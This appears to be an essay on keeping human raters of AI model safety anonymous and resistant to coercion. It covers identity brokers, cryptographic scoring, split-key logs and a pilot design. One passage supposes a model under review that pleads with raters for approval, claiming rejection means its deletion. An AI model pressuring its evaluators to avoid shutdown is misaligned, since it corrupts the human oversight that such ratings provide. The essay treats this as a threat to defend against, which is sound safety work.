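The simplest protection is to replace each rater's name with a code. Community Notes, a program on the social network X, does this. Its volunteers rate short notes that add context to posts. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) analyses 108,169 of these ratings from 42,521 raters, who appear in the public data only under pseudonyms. Anyone can follow an account's history, but only the platform should know who owns the account.

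A code used in place of a rater's name can still reveal who she is. *Beyond Fair Pay* (2021) describes a flaw at Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, where a worker's ID also identified her account elsewhere on Amazon. A web search for the ID could turn up her product reviews and then her name.

Writing can also reveal who wrote it. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) removed direct identifiers from the profiles of 338 users of the forum Hacker News. An AI agent correctly named 226 of them, for $1 to $4 per profile. These users had linked to their real identities, so they were probably easier to find than people who try to hide.

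*ECHO* (Wang and Luo, 2026) matched unsigned reviews to the reviewers' own papers. The method ranked the right paper first 34.6% of the time, out of a typical pool of 414, and some of the signal remained even after an AI system rewrote the text.

NVIDIA's raters wrote much less about each comparison than a peer reviewer writes about a paper, but a rater who explained 2,000 comparisons in 30 words each would write 60,000 words under one code. Where secrecy matters, raters should choose their reasons from a fixed list and get a new code for each project.

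*Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) argues that publishing individual labels under random codes usually carries little risk. This is probably true of medical images, where few people would pay for a false label and the data contain no writing, but it is a poor guide to safety ratings.

The next step is an identity broker, a separate organisation that hires, checks and pays the raters. The broker holds names and codes, and the labelling platform holds codes and labels, so neither has both names and labels. Contracts and separate computers are enough for a basic version.

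Cryptography can hide even the code from the broker. *PrePaMS* (Meißner, Erb and colleagues, 2024) adapts an old system in which students collect a sticker for each study they join and exchange a full set for course credit. Nobody can tell which studies the stickers came from. *PrePaMS* replaces the stickers with digital signatures that a participant disguises before redeeming them, and it protects her privacy even if the researchers and the payment service work together. The team built a working prototype, but it doesn't check the quality of answers, and participants must hide their network addresses by other means.

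Anonymity could also let one person answer the same item several times. *ZebraLancer* (Lu, Tang and Wang, 2018) solves this with logins that anyone can link if a worker answers the same task twice, but not if she answers two different tasks.

### Scoring people without knowing them

Quality scores are harder to reconcile with anonymity, because a score summarises a worker's history and anonymity hides it. Damle, Chatzopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *AVeCQ*, built a system that offers both:

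1. A registration authority checks the worker's identity and gives her a starting score in a sealed form that other people can't read and she can't change.
2. To join a task, she proves that her score is above a threshold, such as 75%, without revealing the score or her past work.
3. The requester, who set the task, adds to the sealed score without opening it and proves to her that the change follows the published rule.
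4. A one-time tag exposes anyone who tries to reuse an older, better score.

The whole process took less than eight minutes for an image-labelling job with 39 workers. But the system's three main security definitions don't cover coercion. Each worker encrypts her answer using random numbers she chooses herself. If she gives a briber those numbers, he can repeat the encryption and find her answer in the public record, so she can prove to him how she answered even though she is anonymous.

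A platform also needs a safe basis for the score. In September 2022, Community Notes began scoring contributors on whether their ratings matched the eventual verdict on each note, and let only those with high enough scores write notes. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of raters on the minority side of the platform's main divide then fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Among 1,202 people active before and after the change, the correlation between how well a note fitted their viewpoint and how helpful they rated it fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

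We would expect this if people hid their disagreement to protect their scores. Elon Musk also bought Twitter that October, so the new rule may not explain all of the change. Alimohammadi and colleagues would instead give more weight to contributors whose ratings are predictable, even if they disagree with the majority. Under coercion, this could give more weight to obedient raters, because their ratings are predictable too.

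Scoring raters only on items with known answers avoids rewarding them for agreement. *Dragoon* (Lu, Tang and Wang, 2020) lets a requester prove how a worker did on these test items while revealing only the worker's answers to them. Running one image-labelling job this way cost about $2 in handling fees, compared with at least $4 on Mechanical Turk. The requester, in this case the developer, can still decrypt every answer, so the method protects workers from the public but not from the developer.

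Even a score based on test items can reveal a rater's answer. If a daily score covers 20 test items, one mistake lowers it by five points, and a manager who knows the items may be able to work out which one the rater missed. A quarterly grade of "good", "needs training" or "not accepted" will rarely depend on one answer. But the rater then loses useful feedback, because test items can also teach, as *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) points out.

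### Records that need two keys

The safest way to keep raters' identities secret is to delete the records that identify them. Before publishing *dopanim* (2024), a dataset of animal photographs, researchers deleted everything that connected the annotators to their real names. A developer that did this could not find out who had given a suspicious set of labels, or check whether that person needed help.

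A sealed log hides the ratings but lets two parties open them together. The platform encrypts the labels and codes with a key K, picks a random number A, and calculates B = K − A, wrapping around if the result is negative. It gives A to one party and B to the other, then deletes K and its own readable copy of the records. Neither party can learn anything about K from its own number, but together they can add the numbers, with the same wraparound, to recover K and decrypt the records.

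If either party loses its number, the log stays shut forever. Elections use a more flexible version, and Keeler and Smyth give the example of five trustees, any three of whom can decrypt. With three key holders and a rule that any two can open the log, the risks compare as follows, assuming each holder independently has a 5% chance of being corrupt and a 5% chance of losing the key:

| | Both of two holders | Any two of three holders |
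|---|---|---|
| Corrupt holders can open the log | 0.25% | 0.73% |
| Lost keys leave the log shut | 9.75% | 0.73% |

The second arrangement seems better for raters, since a log that nobody can open protects a corrupt rater as well as an honest one.

### A design for 200 safety raters

No published system appears to combine all these parts for AI feedback. Suppose a developer wants 200 people to judge whether 4,000 answers from a new model are safe, with five raters for each answer. The evaluation could run like this:

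1. A broker hires the raters in several countries, pays them by the hour and gives each a new code.
2. A separate company runs the rating platform and assigns answers at random. Each rater judges 100 saved answers and picks her reasons from a fixed list.
3. Within two weeks, each rater spends a morning in a room run by the broker, with no phones and no screen recording. She rates 20 of her answers again, chosen because someone might pay to change them, and she can change any of the other 80. Only her final labels count.
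4. The platform mixes in ten known-answer items per rater and sends the broker a quarterly grade for each code.
5. Raters with a different employer re-rate 200 of the answers for an independent auditor.
6. The developer receives the overall failure rate and, some weeks later, a sample of failed answers. The platform then seals the log. The broker, the auditor and a raters' union hold the keys, and any two of them can open it.

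The figure of ten test items per rater follows a rule of thumb in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021), which suggests using as many test items as the square root of the number of labels a worker gives. The rule comes from estimation tasks, such as guessing prices, so a safety team may need more test items.

The morning in the room serves the same purpose as a polling booth. It resembles schemes that let a coerced voter vote again, but the rater is guaranteed a private moment, so she doesn't need a fake credential. Her visit reveals nothing because every rater has to go.

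### Three attacks on the design

A briber might offer a rater money to approve answers about his product and ask for a photograph of each approval. She can take the money, send the photographs, and then change the labels in the room. The only result he sees is the failure rate for all 4,000 answers, from which he can learn almost nothing about her labels.

A hidden camera would defeat this safeguard, so the broker would have to enforce its ban on phones. Gat (2026), in *Publicly Understandable Electronic Voting*, accepts imperfect protection against coercion partly because phones already let voters prove how they voted. He cites a former Israeli minister who posted a video of her husband in the polling booth and wrote that she had required him to film his vote.

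The design also can't stop a rater who chooses to label as she was paid to, but random assignment limits the damage. If 40 of the 200 raters sold their labels, they would hold a majority on about 5.6% of the panels. On Community Notes, by contrast, contributors can choose what to rate, so a group can target the same note. In a simulation in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), once about 20% of raters coordinated and misrated their targets most of the time, none of the helpful notes they targeted appeared.

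A team leader at the broker wants the model to pass. He knows the raters' names but can't see their labels, so he can't tell which raters were strict and can't punish them or leave them out of the next evaluation.

He can still tell all 200 raters that the contract depends on a good result. He can then tell from the failure rate whether they complied, so secrecy offers no protection against a threat made to the whole group. Comparing their ratings with the second team's might reveal the effect. If the two teams normally disagree on 30% of close calls, and all 200 re-rated answers are close calls, the comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about 11 percentage points. It would probably miss the shift of about six points that a mild hint could cause, which would take about 750 answers to detect.

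**An AI agent appeals to the reviewer.** The model under review includes a plea for approval in its answer, claiming that a rejection will lead to its deletion. It has no access to the rater's name and can't contact her, so it has little to threaten her with. But all five raters read the plea, and those who return to the answer in the room read it again. Codes, brokers and sealed logs don't stop the plea from influencing them. If the second team sees only independent evidence, it can catch a resulting error, except on questions of taste.

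| Layer | Briber | Supervisor | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codes and a broker | Little help if he already knows the rater | Stops punishment of individuals | Hides whom to threaten |
| Second rating in a private room | Makes screenshots worthless | Little help | None |
| Only totals for the developer | Hides who obeyed | Little help against a threat to everyone | None |
| Second team with another employer | Catches widespread bribery | Catches a large shift | Helps if independent evidence exists |
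| What gets through | Hidden cameras and willing sellers | A mild hint to everyone | Persuasion on matters of taste |

### The price in labels and feedback

The basic evaluation needs 20,000 labels. The private room adds 4,000, the test items 2,000 and the second team 1,000, for a total of 27,000, or 35% more. If the second team re-rates 750 answers instead of 200, the increase is about 49%. The developer also has to pay for rooms in several countries, and raters who live far from one can't take part.

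Raters lose more than the developer does. They no longer learn which answers they got wrong, which makes it harder to improve or to contest a bad grade. The platform could partly replace this feedback with practice sessions that use retired test items and fully explain each answer. A rater who wanted to appeal could ask the auditor to check her grade, identifying herself by code rather than by name. The developer loses the written explanations that help engineers understand why an answer failed.

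These costs would be hard to justify for millions of ordinary comparisons, but they are modest for a few evaluations a year that decide whether a company releases a model.

### Whether trust only moves to the broker

A sceptic could say that the design replaces an untrustworthy employer with an untrustworthy broker. The broker knows all 200 names, runs the rooms and holds one of the keys. OpenReview was also a trusted intermediary, and a single bug exposed its reviewers' identities.

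OpenReview held both links, whereas here the broker holds names and codes, and the platform holds codes and labels. To check whether a rater obeyed, a coercer has to corrupt the broker and at least one other party. This is much harder than corrupting one, provided the two don't share an owner or computer supplier, or depend on the same developer. A fund like the one that paid Gujarat's pollution auditors could pay both.

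This only partly answers the objection. A coercer would need two corrupt parties to check how a rater labelled an item, but the broker alone could reveal who the raters are. The people who harassed ICLR's reviewers had to know who the reviewers were, and with a list of 200 safety raters, a coercer would also know whom to target. The broker should therefore keep as little identifying data as possible, for example by deleting old codes once the period for investigations ends. Raters also need a way to signal duress to someone outside the broker.

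The broker could also cheat by filming the screens in its own rooms. Inspectors from the raters' union could make unannounced visits, but the raters would still have to trust that the inspectors had found every camera.

### A pilot with hired bribers

A developer could test the design on 200 raters who agree in advance to take part in a security exercise. Half would use the new system, and the other half would use ordinary named accounts with feedback after every test item.

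Hired testers would offer each rater money to approve a particular bad answer and demand a screenshot. The researchers would secretly tell half the raters in each group to obey and the other half to take the money and defy the order if they could. The testers would then guess who had obeyed. With 50 raters given each instruction, the estimate of the testers' advantage, calculated as for a coercer in an election, would have a margin of error of up to 20 percentage points, which is precise enough to show whether screenshots still prove what a rater approved.

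In a second round, the testers would receive only the broker's records, then only the platform's, and try each time to match names to labels using AI tools like those of Lermen and colleagues. If they succeeded with either set alone, the split would have failed.

The pilot should also measure how secrecy affects rating quality. Suppose raters get 85% of known-answer items right, and the correlation between answers from the same rater is 0.05. With 100 known-answer items per rater, the pilot would have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in accuracy of about 3.5 percentage points.

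If the testers did little better than chance and accuracy didn't fall, developers could use the design against outside bribers. If accuracy fell, they could restore some feedback and run the test again. The pilot would be too small to measure the effect of a supervisor's mild hint. It also couldn't reproduce the fear a real threat causes, because its participants would have agreed to an exercise. A rater who fears for her family might leave the false label in place even in a room where nobody can see her change it.
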